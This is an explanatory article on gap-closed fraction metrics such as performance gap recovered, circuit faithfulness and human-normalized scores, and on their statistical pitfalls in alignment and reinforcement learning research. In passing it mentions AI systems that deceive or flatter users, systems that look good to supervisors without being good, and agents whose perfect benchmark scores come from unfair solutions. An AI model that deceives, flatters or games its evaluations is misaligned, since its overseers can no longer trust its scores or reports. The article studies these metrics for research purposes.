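# Fraction-of-gap-closed metrics as measures of progress in AI alignment

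## What does it mean to close part of a gap?

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend, often report progress as the share of a gap that a method closes. They choose a low reference score and a high one, measure where the method's score falls between them, and report that it recovered, say, 60% of the distance. This gap-closed fraction has different names in different experiments, including performance gap recovered, faithfulness, loss recovered and headroom closed, but the arithmetic is the same.

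The word "alignment" has no settled definition. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, gives a common one, in which an AI's goals, values and behaviours all match what its makers or operators intended. It adds that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so much current research works with the behavioural part alone, or "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines alignment by contrast with capability. It calls a language model capable of a task if some modest intervention, such as a little further training on good examples, would make it perform well. It calls the model misaligned if it is capable of the task but still performs poorly when simply asked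 to do it.

Defined that way, misalignment is a gap between what a model could do and what people get out of it. Ajeya Cotra illustrated this gap in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, probably enough to give better health advice than a person would get on Reddit. By default, though, it continued a prompt as a random internet user would.

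Developers usually narrow this gap by having people judge a model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators rate the outputs and training reinforces the behaviour they rate highly. This works as long as the evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

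Much alignment research targets this setting, in which people must supervise systems whose work they cannot reliably check. Methods meant to help them are called scalable oversight. An older definition, from Amodei and colleagues in 2016, stresses the scarcity of human attention, while Bowman and colleagues stress systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions and finds no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the available evidence comes from experiments.

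Those experiments need ground truth, meaning labels or answers that the experimenters accept as correct and use to score a system. The target setting may have none. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that nobody will have these labels for tasks humans cannot evaluate. They use ground truth today "for scientific and evaluation purposes."

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations. Its gap-closed fractions have the same form as those for supervision methods, but they measure explanations.

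### The formula

The calculation uses three scores. The floor is the score that counts as 0%, the ceiling is the score that counts as 100%, and the achieved score is what the tested method gets.

$$\text{gap-closed fraction} = \frac{\text{achieved score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose a weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the best available version of a strong model answers 80%, and a new training method gets the strong model to 72%. The method gained 12 points out of a possible 20, so it closed 60% of the gap. Now suppose the supervisor starts at 78%, the best version still answers 80%, and the method gets the strong model to 79.2%. The gain is 1.2 points out of a possible 2, so the method again closed 60% of the gap.

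| Case | Floor | Achieved | Ceiling | Gain (points) | Gap (points) | Fraction closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | 60% | 72% | 80% | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| Narrow gap | 78% | 79.2% | 80% | 1.2 | 2 | 60% |
| Burns and colleagues, language tasks | 72% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 10 | 60% |

On a test of 1,000 questions, the wide-gap method gets 120 more answers right and the narrow-gap method gets 12 more. The last row is a real result. Its floor is the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained with correct labels on a strong model's internal activations. Its ceiling is the accuracy of the whole model after training on the same labels. Training the model on a weaker model's labels before fitting the probe to the correct ones gave 78% accuracy.

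The fraction therefore doesn't show the size of the gap, and a reader who wants to know it needs the raw scores. Noise also has a larger effect when the gap is narrow. In the second row, an error of half a point in the achieved score would change the result by 25 percentage points.

The units drop out too, and that is deliberate. If one multiplies all three inputs by the same number, or adds the same number to each, the fraction stays where it was. It also works for scores where lower is better, such as a language model's prediction loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the text that actually follows. With a floor of 5, an achieved loss of 3.2 and a ceiling of 3, both differences are negative and the fraction is 1.8/2, or 90%. (The "ceiling" is then the lowest of the three numbers, which takes some getting used to.)

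The fraction is negative if a method ends up below the floor and exceeds 100% if it passes the ceiling. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), an interpretability study, reports values above 100% as overshoot and does not cap them.

Researchers should set the floor as carefully as the ceiling. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) examines agents that play video games whose levels are generated by a program, so that researchers can test an agent on levels it has never seen. The study used the measured score of random play as the floor, which made it possible to tell a low score from one that was worse than random. On unseen levels, one agent earned 5.1 times the random score when it drew its moves from its own probabilities, but less than the random score when it always made its most probable move.

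### Four kinds of ceiling

A reported 100% may not mean complete success, because it depends on what the experimenters put at the top of the scale. Current research uses four quite different reference points for the top.

One possible ceiling is the score of a model trained on ground truth. Burns and colleagues first train a small model on correct labels and use it to label new examples. They then train a larger model, the student, on those flawed labels, and train another copy of the larger model on correct labels to set the ceiling. The fraction of the gap between the small model's score and the ceiling that the student closes is called performance gap recovered, or PGR. At 100%, the flawed labels have drawn out as much of the larger model's ability as correct labels would have, which they describe as "everything the strong model knows." If the ceiling model scores 82%, a student that recovers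 the entire gap still gets 18% of the questions wrong. The ceiling also depends on the training method. When the team added a training step that improved both the student and the ceiling model, they applied it to both and recomputed PGR, because comparing the improved student with the old ceiling would have overstated its progress.

Expert performance can also serve as the ceiling. In a sandwiching experiment, which Cotra proposed, non-experts supervise a model that is better than they are at some task but worse than experts, who only check the result at the end. A commenter on her post compared the problem to that of a business owner who knows no law and needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. In this analogy, the ceiling is the contract that an owner trained in law would have written. The commenter thought people had faced this problem for centuries without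 finding a good solution.

When 100% of the gap is closed, the non-experts and the model together do as well as the experts would. Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision, which is awkward because the target setting includes systems that outperform the best experts. Their own experiment scored participants against existing answer keys instead of using experts. They accepted that this made it harder to tell how well an expert could have got the model to perform.

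In interpretability the ceiling is usually the network's own behaviour. A circuit is a part of a neural network that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. To test the claim they ablate the rest, which means replacing its activations with uninformative values such as their averages over a dataset, and see how much of the behaviour survives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a model *M* as

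$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

with each difference averaged over a dataset. Here *m* is a measure of the behaviour, *m(C)* its value when only the circuit is intact, *m(M)* its value for the intact network and *m(∅)* its value with everything ablated. This is the general formula with new letters.

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit matches the full model, regardless of whether the model's answers are correct. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, a faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit and the full model favour one answer over another by the same margin. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* looks for the circuits behind refusal and behind sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and counts a circuit as faithful at 85% or above. A sycophancy circuit at 100% would reproduce the model's sycophancy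 in full. A circuit at 120% is no better than one at 100%, because it departs from the network it should explain.

The remaining ceiling is a perfect benchmark score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods against ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. Their floor is the target model's score before the new training, and their ceiling is 1, a perfect score. The fraction is then the share of the original shortfall that the method removes. For example, a model that goes from 50% honest answers to 91% has closed 82% of the gap. A model that closes the whole gap gets a perfect score on the test, but the test may not fully capture the failure. Anthropic's August 2026 summary of the study calls such evaluations proxies for real-world misalignment, and notes that some failures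 are so rare or so recent that no benchmark for them exists.

Unlike the other three ceilings, a perfect score may never have been reached. Experimenters can measure the model trained on correct labels, the expert and the intact network, but a small model may be unable to score 1 under any training. The choice of ceiling can halve a result. The method that went from 60% to 72% closed 60% of the gap to a ceiling of 80%, but only 30% of the gap to a perfect score (12 points out of 40). Percentages based on different kinds of ceiling therefore should not be ranked together.

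### Why researchers wanted such a number

A summary of Cotra's post for the Alignment Newsletter begins with the common complaint that it is hard to do good AI safety work without feedback loops. Burns and colleagues saw the same problem in earlier work. They wrote that most of it either addressed superhuman systems through theory and toy examples, or studied people supervising existing models, where the challenge of supervising superhuman systems does not yet arise. They wanted a setup that kept some of that challenge and still let researchers test ideas and revise them based on the results.

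The fraction suits that purpose because it puts different tasks on one scale. Their experiments covered 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and the human preference data behind ChatGPT. Raw accuracies on these are not directly comparable, but the team could plot PGR the same way for all three and take its median across the language datasets. Chen and colleagues go further and combine several benchmarks for the same failure using a geometric mean. A method that closes 80% of one gap and 20% of another scores 40%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average, and a method that leaves any benchmark at its floor scores zero.

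The metric also sets a visible goal, and anyone can see which of two methods came closer to it, provided the models and data are the same. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, call this kind of problem "outcome-gradable", meaning that a computer can score each attempt without a person judging the idea behind it. This let them hand the search for methods to AI agents. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, says the team chose the problem because it has a single, objective measure of success, and acknowledges that most alignment problems are much less neat. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to finding metrics worth optimising.

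Whether a metric is worth optimising depends partly on whether the measured gap represents the real one. A small model's mistakes may not resemble those of a person supervising a superhuman system, and it may be impossible to measure the real gap's ceiling. A commenter on Cotra's post expected the most likely failure to be "you get what you can measure", meaning systems that look good to their supervisors without being good. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem to watch for. She doubted that human feedback alone would produce the most impressive results, and endorsed keeping the experts and any data from them entirely out of training.

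The other question is whether closing part of the gap is useful when safety requires closing all of it. Bowman and colleagues want techniques that let non-experts align a model correctly "on the first attempt", with no expert to catch their errors. Burns and colleagues write that high-stakes use will require an extremely high degree of trust, which strong benchmark performance alone cannot provide. A method that closes 80% of the gap removes most of the harm if harm is proportional to the number of errors. But if a single undetected failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the remaining 20% may leave people about as exposed as before.

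## What can go wrong with a score set between a floor and a ceiling?

Machine learning researchers used gap-closed fractions for video games years before they used them for alignment. The Arcade Learning Environment lets researchers test general game-playing programs on Atari 2600 games. Each game has its own scoring scale. A professional tester won at Pong by about 15 points and scored about 42,000 in Seaquest, so Seaquest would almost entirely determine an average of their raw scores. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) proposed placing each score between a low and a high reference for the same game.

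The choice of reference scores caused problems from the start. When the scale ran from zero to the average score of random play, agents that scored 10 to 20 in Freeway got normalised scores in the thousands, because random play scores almost nothing in that game. Human scores were another option, but the paper warned that people often play without trying to maximise the score and bring knowledge that a general program lacks.

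Google DeepMind used human scores anyway when it presented the deep Q-network, a program that learned Atari games from only the screen and the score, in 2015. On its scale, random play is 0% and a professional human games tester is 100% (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015, *From Pixels to Actions*). The network reached over 75% of the tester's level on more than half of the 49 games. Researchers still use those reference scores. For example, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) copies them as fixed constants for 26 games.

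The tester was far from the best human player. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) put the human world records for 58 games on the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%, and found a median of about 4,400%. Replacing the tester's score with the records as the ceiling lowered the median for an agent called Rainbow from a published figure of about 200% to 4.2%. Later agents did much better, but *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) still gives medians of only about 25% to 51% on the world-record scale. On the tester's scale, *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) lists a median of 2,041% for an agent called MuZero.

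### Which average?

With fractions this spread out, a few games can dominate the mean. The median has the opposite weakness, since an agent can score zero on nearly half of the games without changing it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) also found that the median depends heavily on chance when a team makes only a few runs, as most had. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 games and found that estimating the median precisely took roughly 50 to 100 runs, more than most projects can manage.

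"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting the interquartile mean with a confidence interval. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. It needs fewer runs than the median to give a reliable estimate, and a single outlier can't dominate it.

Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) object in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that trimming often removes whole games rather than fluke results, because agents tend to fail at the same games. They split 26 games into an easier and a harder half, based on how well earlier agents had done relative to humans. Of the agents compared, the one with the best overall mean, 146% of the tester's level, did worst on the harder half, where its average was 21 times lower than on the easier half. This objection probably matters even more in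 safety work, where the worst quarter of results may contain most of the harm.

Atari researchers have largely kept the 2015 scale and adopted the 2021 statistics. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, report interquartile means of 0.84 for an existing agent and 0.96 for their own, with 95% intervals from five runs per game. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports the median, mean and interquartile mean, along with the average shortfall from the human score. Reporting several averages is sensible because the ranking can depend on which one is used. One method in *SUN* (2026), a study of agents that explore mazes and other environments, comes second by interquartile mean but fifth by median. It collapses on some runs of the two hardest mazes, and the interquartile mean excludes those runs.

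The same arithmetic now appears in tests of AI agents on engineering and research tasks, with a wider mix of ceilings. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), six tasks have an exact best answer, such as solving every chess puzzle, and six have an estimated engineering limit. Others use a margin beyond the best known result, a model of what is attainable, or a target the task's designers picked. The scores "are not percentages of human capability," according to the paper. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of interactive puzzles, uses a human ceiling. It ranks the people who finished a level by how few actions they needed and takes the upper-median player, for example the third best of five.

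### Small gaps

Suppose a weak supervisor scores 78%, the ceiling is 80% and a method scores 79%. The method seems to have closed half of a 2-point gap. Suppose also that the three scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 1 point, which is about what a test of 1,600 questions gives at this accuracy.

The difference between two such scores has a standard error of √2, or 1.4 points. The gap is therefore 2 points give or take 1.4, and even if its true size is 2, an experiment has about an 8% chance of finding the ceiling below the floor. The standard confidence interval for a ratio, which the statistician Edgar Fieller devised, has no limits at all here. At the 95% level the data are compatible with every fraction, including minus 300% and plus 300%. With the same errors and a 20-point gap, the estimate would be 50% with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. (If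 all three models answer the same questions, their errors partly cancel, which helps.)

Gaps this small occur in practice. For Double Dunk, a basketball game, Aitchison and colleagues list a random score of −18.55 and a human score of −16.4. A two-point basket therefore changes an agent's normalized score by 93 percentage points, and a drawn game gives a normalized score of 863%.

Medical statisticians ran into the same problem in the 1990s. A trial that waits for deaths or heart attacks can take years, so researchers would like to judge a drug by an earlier sign such as blood pressure, which they call a surrogate endpoint. In 1992 Laurence Freedman, Barry Graubard and Arthur Schatzkin proposed measuring how much of a treatment's effect the surrogate explains. One estimates the effect on the final outcome, β, and then estimates it again with the surrogate held fixed, β_S:

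$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

If no effect remains once the surrogate is held fixed, the surrogate explains 100% of the effect. This percentage is a gap-closed fraction, with the full effect as its floor and no remaining effect as its ceiling.

The denominator is the treatment effect, and many useful drugs have modest effects that trials measure with large errors. Danyu Lin, Thomas Fleming and Victor De Gruttola showed in 1997 that the estimate of the proportion explained is too imprecise to be useful unless the treatment effect is very large compared with its standard error. Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs added in 1998 that the proportion can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a drug prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients by lowering blood pressure and causes 5 by damaging the liver. The net effect is 5 deaths prevented, but with blood pressure held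 fixed only the harm remains, so β_S is −5 and the proportion explained is 200%. A reader who treated any value over 100% as a perfect score would miss the liver damage.

### The scale

The fraction of the gap closed can depend on the scale used to measure performance. Suppose the floor is 50% accuracy, the method gets 90% and the ceiling is 99%. The method has closed 40 of 49 points, or 82% of the gap. Statisticians often prefer to measure probabilities in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. On that scale, the same method has closed 48% of the gap.

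| Scale | Floor | Achieved | Ceiling | Fraction closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Log-odds | 0 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 48% |
| Tenfold cuts in the error rate, starting from 100% | 0.30 | 1 | 2 | 41% |
| Chance of ten right answers in a row | 0.1% | 34.9% | 90.4% | 38% |

All four rows are correct. Accuracy is a reasonable scale if every error matters equally, since the method removes 40 of the 49 errors per hundred questions that the ceiling model removes. It is a poor scale if a job needs many correct steps in sequence. If a job has a hundred steps and errors are independent, the ceiling model finishes 37% of jobs and the method finishes about one in 38,000, so the method closes less than 0.01% of the gap.

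Some benchmarks use a logarithmic scale. AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine learning research tasks, sets its floor at the worst score any agent obtained and its ceiling at the best published result. According to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), it then measures each score by the logarithm of its distance from a perfect one, so that progress near the top counts for more. This makes a perfect score infinite, and agents do get perfect scores. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports an infinite score on a language test where the best published accuracy was 96.2% and at least one run got everything right. The paper notes that such scores usually come from unfair solutions.

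### The order of averaging

A method gains 20 points on a task with a 40-point gap and loses 2 points on a task with a 2-point gap. If we add up the points before dividing, the method gains 18 out of 42 points, or 43% of the gap. If we calculate each task's fraction first, we get 50% and −100%, which average to −25%.

The pooled figure gives each point the same weight. The mean of the fractions gives each task the same weight, so a point on the second task counts twenty times as much as a point on the first. Pooling is safer when gaps are small, but it requires a common unit, and there is no sensible way to add Pong points to Seaquest points. (Circuit researchers, too, have to decide whether to average before or after dividing.)

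Averaging across measures can lower the ceiling. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on machine learning research, sets the best human method's score at 50 on each measure. The overall human score is only 42.6, mostly because no single human method is best on every measure.

Physics teachers have long faced this problem. In 1998 Richard Hake compared 62 introductory mechanics courses, with about 6,500 students in total, by their "normalized gain", the rise in a class's average test score divided by the largest possible rise.

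$$g = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{100 - \text{before}}$$

The 14 traditional courses averaged 0.23, and the 48 courses in which students actively worked through problems averaged 0.48. The result strongly influenced how universities teach physics.

Hake used class averages, and averaging the students' individual gains can give a very different result. If one student in a class of two goes from 40 to 70 and the other drops from 90 to 80, the class average rises from 65 to 75, which closes 29% of the gap to 100. The students' individual gains are 50% and −100%, which average −25%. Jeffrey Marx and Karen Cummings proposed in 2007 dividing a loss by the starting score instead of the gap. The second student's result is then −11%, and no student's result can be below −100%.

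Other critics asked whether the gain is fair to classes that start at different levels. Hake had found almost no correlation between a course's gain and its starting score. But in 2005, Vincent Coletta and Jeffrey Phillips found a positive correlation among students in active courses at three of the four universities they studied, so a course could get a higher gain because of who enrolled. The same doubt applies whenever two alignment methods start from different floors.

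### When the gap vanishes and the errors remain

Averaging over the questions of a single test can hide as much as averaging over tasks. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) studied contaminated models, which score higher than they should because they have seen test questions in training. Several methods try to suppress the memorised answers and recover the score the model would have had without contamination. Researchers had judged these methods by the difference between the treated model's average score and a clean model's.

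The difference between the two averages can be zero even when the score on every question is wrong. If a method pushes the scores on half of the questions too low and leaves the other half too high by the same amount, the errors cancel.

To see whether this happens in practice, the team trained a clean version of the language model Llama-2, then trained it further on half of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They sampled 50 answers to each question from every model to estimate its probability of solving the question. A method called LNE-blocking cut the difference in averages from 0.319 to 0.024. This closed 93% of the gap, more than any other method did.

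The method looked much worse when measured question by question. Some questions stayed too high and others ended up too low, by amounts that average 0.104 and 0.084 over the whole test. These errors partly cancel in the difference in averages, but the per-question measure adds them, giving a total error of 0.188, compared with 0.379 with no treatment. By this measure, the method closed 50% of the gap.

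Even on this measure, a fake method that makes the model fail every question does fairly well, with an error of 0.219, because the clean model also fails many of the questions almost every time. Hou and colleagues therefore grouped the questions by how often the clean model solves them and gave each group equal weight. The fake method then came last. LNE-blocking's error was 0.293, compared with 0.326 with no treatment, so it closed 10% of the gap.

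So the same set of experiments supports 93%, 50% or 10%. RailCap does best on the grouped measure, which warrants some suspicion because the same team designed both. But the cancellation follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on how well RailCap works. Sampling noise is also too small to explain it, because two batches of 50 answers from the same clean model differed by an average of only 0.041 per question.

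An alignment method could have the same problem. A student model could match the ceiling's accuracy but get different questions wrong, including some that the weak supervisor got right.

### Below 0% and above 100%

Researchers disagree about what to do with fractions outside the range 0 to 1. *OWE-Bench* sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune the settings of a training run, allows negative scores but limits them to −1 so that tasks with small gaps cannot dominate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves all values unchanged.

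Setting negative scores to zero hides harm and can make noise look like progress. In the two-task example, it turns an average of −25% into +25%. A useless method that by chance scores +50% on half of the tasks and −50% on the rest averages zero, but it averages 25% once the negative scores are set to zero. Capping scores at 100% is less serious, but it makes two methods above the ceiling look equal.

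These problems sometimes matter little. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) scored one coding system on the same 522 tasks under four conventions, with and without a floor or a cap, and got means between 0.297 and 0.322. The ranking of systems was the same under all four. But the spread in means was about a quarter of the improvement that the paper reports for one of its techniques, so a difference in conventions between two papers could create or erase a fair part of such a gain.

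### Arithmetic and geometric means

An older dispute about computer speed is over which mean to use for ratios. James Smith's *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988) gives the example of one computer that runs two programs in 1 second and 1,000 seconds, and another that runs them in 10 and 100.

If a second computer takes 10 times as long as the first on one program and a tenth as long on another, the arithmetic mean of the two ratios is 5.05, so the second computer seems about five times slower. If the second computer is the reference instead, the first seems about five times slower. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean, which for two ratios is the square root of their product. Here it is 1 whichever computer is the reference.

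Smith replied that this is consistent but "consistently wrong." The first computer needs 1,001 seconds for the two jobs and the second needs 110, so the second is about nine times as fast. He advised adding the times before dividing by a reference, which amounts to pooling.

One advantage of averaging gap-closed fractions with a geometric mean is that moving a ceiling doesn't change the order of the methods. The geometric mean of the fractions equals the geometric mean of the gains divided by the geometric mean of the gaps, so a new ceiling changes every method's result by the same factor. With an arithmetic mean, a new ceiling can change the order. A new floor can change the order under either mean, and an unrealistically low floor, such as the score of a network with some of its activations set to zero, makes every method look better.

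The geometric mean also gives misleading results below the floor. Two fractions of −25% have a positive product, whose square root is +25%, so anyone who uses this mean has to deal with negative fractions first. The mean is also very sensitive near zero. With two benchmarks, going from 1% to 4% on one of them doubles the result, just as going from 20% to 80% would. That may suit a developer who wants no failure left untreated, as with the combined headroom score of Chen and colleagues, but it also means that a small measurement error on the worst benchmark has a large effect on the total.

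### Reporting rules

Most of these faults are cheap to guard against:

- Print the floor, the achieved score and the ceiling next to every fraction, in their original units.
- Give a confidence interval that includes the errors in all three scores. If the interval for the gap itself includes zero, report the raw difference and leave the fraction out.
- Fix the references before testing the method, as *Apodex Discovery* (2026) does when it builds each task. The Beam developers raised their upper reference as stronger models appeared, and their report accepts that combined scores are directly comparable only under the same references.
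- Choose the scale according to what errors cost. When the ceiling is close to 100%, add the log-odds figure or the ratio of error rates.
- State whether the averaging came before or after the division, and give both results if the tasks share a unit.
- Publish the results for each task without cutting them off, and count the tasks on which the method did worse than the floor.
- If the claim is that a method restores or reproduces a model's behaviour, compare the two models question by question.

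## How much of a strong model's ability can weak supervision recover?

Performance gap recovered (PGR) comes from a 2023 OpenAI experiment, and most later work on weak supervision still reports it. Burns and colleagues studied what happens when a supervisor knows less than the model it trains. Nobody can yet test this with people and a superhuman model, so the researchers used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman model. All were base models from the GPT-4 family, trained only to predict text, and the largest had used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest.

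The small model, the supervisor, trains on correct labels and then labels examples it didn't train on. The large model, the student, trains on the supervisor's labels, while a second copy of the large model trains on correct labels to set the ceiling. The team scores all three models on a separate set of test questions. On the language tasks, the supervisor's labels are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an answer is right.

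The student may not close any of the gap, because training pushes it to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. A student that reproduced them perfectly would have a PGR of zero. The hope is that the large model already has most of the ability it needs. If it was trained on a lot of biology text, for example, mostly correct labels may be enough to get it to identify correct answers, including on some questions that its supervisor got wrong. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when a student outperforms its supervisor in this way.

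### Results by task

The team turned all 22 language datasets into yes-or-no questions, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the chess task, the model reads a game's moves and must produce the best next move. In reward modelling, it predicts which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Developers use such predictions as the reward when they train assistants like ChatGPT.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Most helpful simple change |
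|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | A chain of intermediate-sized models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations: 10 to 20 points more |

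Student models beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but plain training did worst on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers align models. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

The chess results also show a limitation of PGR. Some students with very weak supervisors scored lower than the same large model without fine-tuning. PGR compares the student with its supervisor, so it doesn't measure this damage. Suppose a model solves 50% of puzzles before fine-tuning and 45% after being fine-tuned with a supervisor that solves 30%. If the ceiling is 60%, the PGR is 50%, even though fine-tuning made the model worse.

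### How the confidence loss works

During plain training, a student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once, as it began to pick up the supervisor's mistakes. The confidence loss counters this by mixing the student's own opinion into the labels:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}(x)\big)$$

Here *f(x)* is the student's probability that the answer to question *x* is yes, *f_w(x)* is the supervisor's, and *f̂(x)* is *f(x)* rounded to 0 or 1. CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from the target, and *α* is the weight on the student's own prediction.

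Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being right and the student gives it 80%. Plain training pulls the student down towards 30%. With *α* at 0.5, the target is 65%, halfway between the supervisor's 30% and the student's 80% rounded up to 100%, so the student keeps its answer but loses some confidence. With *α* at 0.75, the target is 82.5%.

The student may entrench its own errors too, so the team started *α* at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as yes. This works because they had balanced the datasets beforehand, and it effectively gives the student the proportion of answers that are right. They got poor results with related losses on highly unbalanced data.

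Even under these conditions, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and it lowered performance on some datasets. Where it worked best, the student's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels it had trained on.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a theoretical reason to want such disagreement. In their analysis, the student's gain over its supervisor is roughly equal to its "misfit", the extent to which it fails to reproduce the supervisor's labels. The student has to be right when it disagrees, and the theory derives this by assuming that the strong model has better internal representations of the data. Two papers from 2026 also emphasize what the student already has. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* attributes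 recovery to knowledge gained in pretraining, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* treats weak supervision as a way of drawing out latent features.

### A ceiling that moves

For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues tried to make the task more familiar to the large student model before training it on any labels. They trained it to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate replies, ignoring which replies people had preferred. This generative finetuning improved both the student and the ceiling model, so they had to recompute PGR.

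A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of ceiling matters. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 62% and the ceiling model 80%, for a PGR of 10%. After generative finetuning, the student scores 68% and the ceiling model 84%. The student has now closed 40% of the gap to the old ceiling, but 33% of the gap to the new one. In the real experiment, PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points even against the new ceiling. In another run, the supervisor also received the extra training, which changes the floor, and PGR again improved.

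One reservation is that some candidate replies came from people or stronger models. The preference labels stayed hidden, but the student still saw good answers that a weak supervisor could not have written.

### Replications and later methods

OpenAI released code for the experiment and announced a $10 million grants programme to get more people working on the problem. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, repeated the language experiments with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen1.5) and a student of 8 billion (Llama 3). PGR was positive on 21 of its 25 datasets. On the other four, every model was nearly perfect, so there was no gap to measure. EleutherAI scored its models by how reliably they rank right answers above wrong ones rather than by accuracy, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

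The basic effect therefore holds up well, but the evidence for the confidence loss is weaker. It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often only about 1% of the time. But tests that account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so where the confidence loss did worse, the gap must have been larger than its typical gain. EleutherAI points out that OpenAI's own results also show little effect at this scale. EleutherAI's other changes, such as having the student relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself, brought no consistent improvement.

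Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that the confidence loss can lower PGR. Their student had 14 billion parameters, and their weakest supervisor was GPT-2, a model from 2019. The loss raised PGR from 46% to 61% on SciQ, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 4% to −11% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. GPT-2 was right only 65% of the time on BoolQ. With a supervisor that was right 79% of the time, the same loss raised PGR from 18% to 33%.

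Their own method trains the student to predict whether it can answer a question. When the predicted probability is above 80%, they use the student's answer. Otherwise they keep the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. This recovered between 15% and 71% of the gap and beat every alternative they tried in all six combinations of supervisor and dataset. However, training the student to make these predictions requires correct labels from another dataset, which the OpenAI students didn't have.

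The effect also depends on the supervisor labelling data similar to its training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), image classifiers learned from a supervisor that labelled pictures unlike those it had trained on. With artificially corrupted photographs, the student did worse than its supervisor for 11 of 19 kinds of corruption.

In the hardest tests so far, from 2026, Wen and colleagues had a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor train a 4-billion-parameter student to judge chat replies, maths solutions and computer code. They took care that models could not solve the tasks by recalling memorised pretraining data. Most earlier methods recovered only about 20% of the gap. On chat replies, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four of these methods and recovered at most 23%, though AI agents later reached 97% on the same task.

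The near-80% figure from 2023 is best read as what can happen under favourable conditions, with a very capable student and yes-or-no questions from public benchmarks. When the task is to predict which replies people prefer, researchers working by hand have more typically recovered 10% to 25% of the gap.

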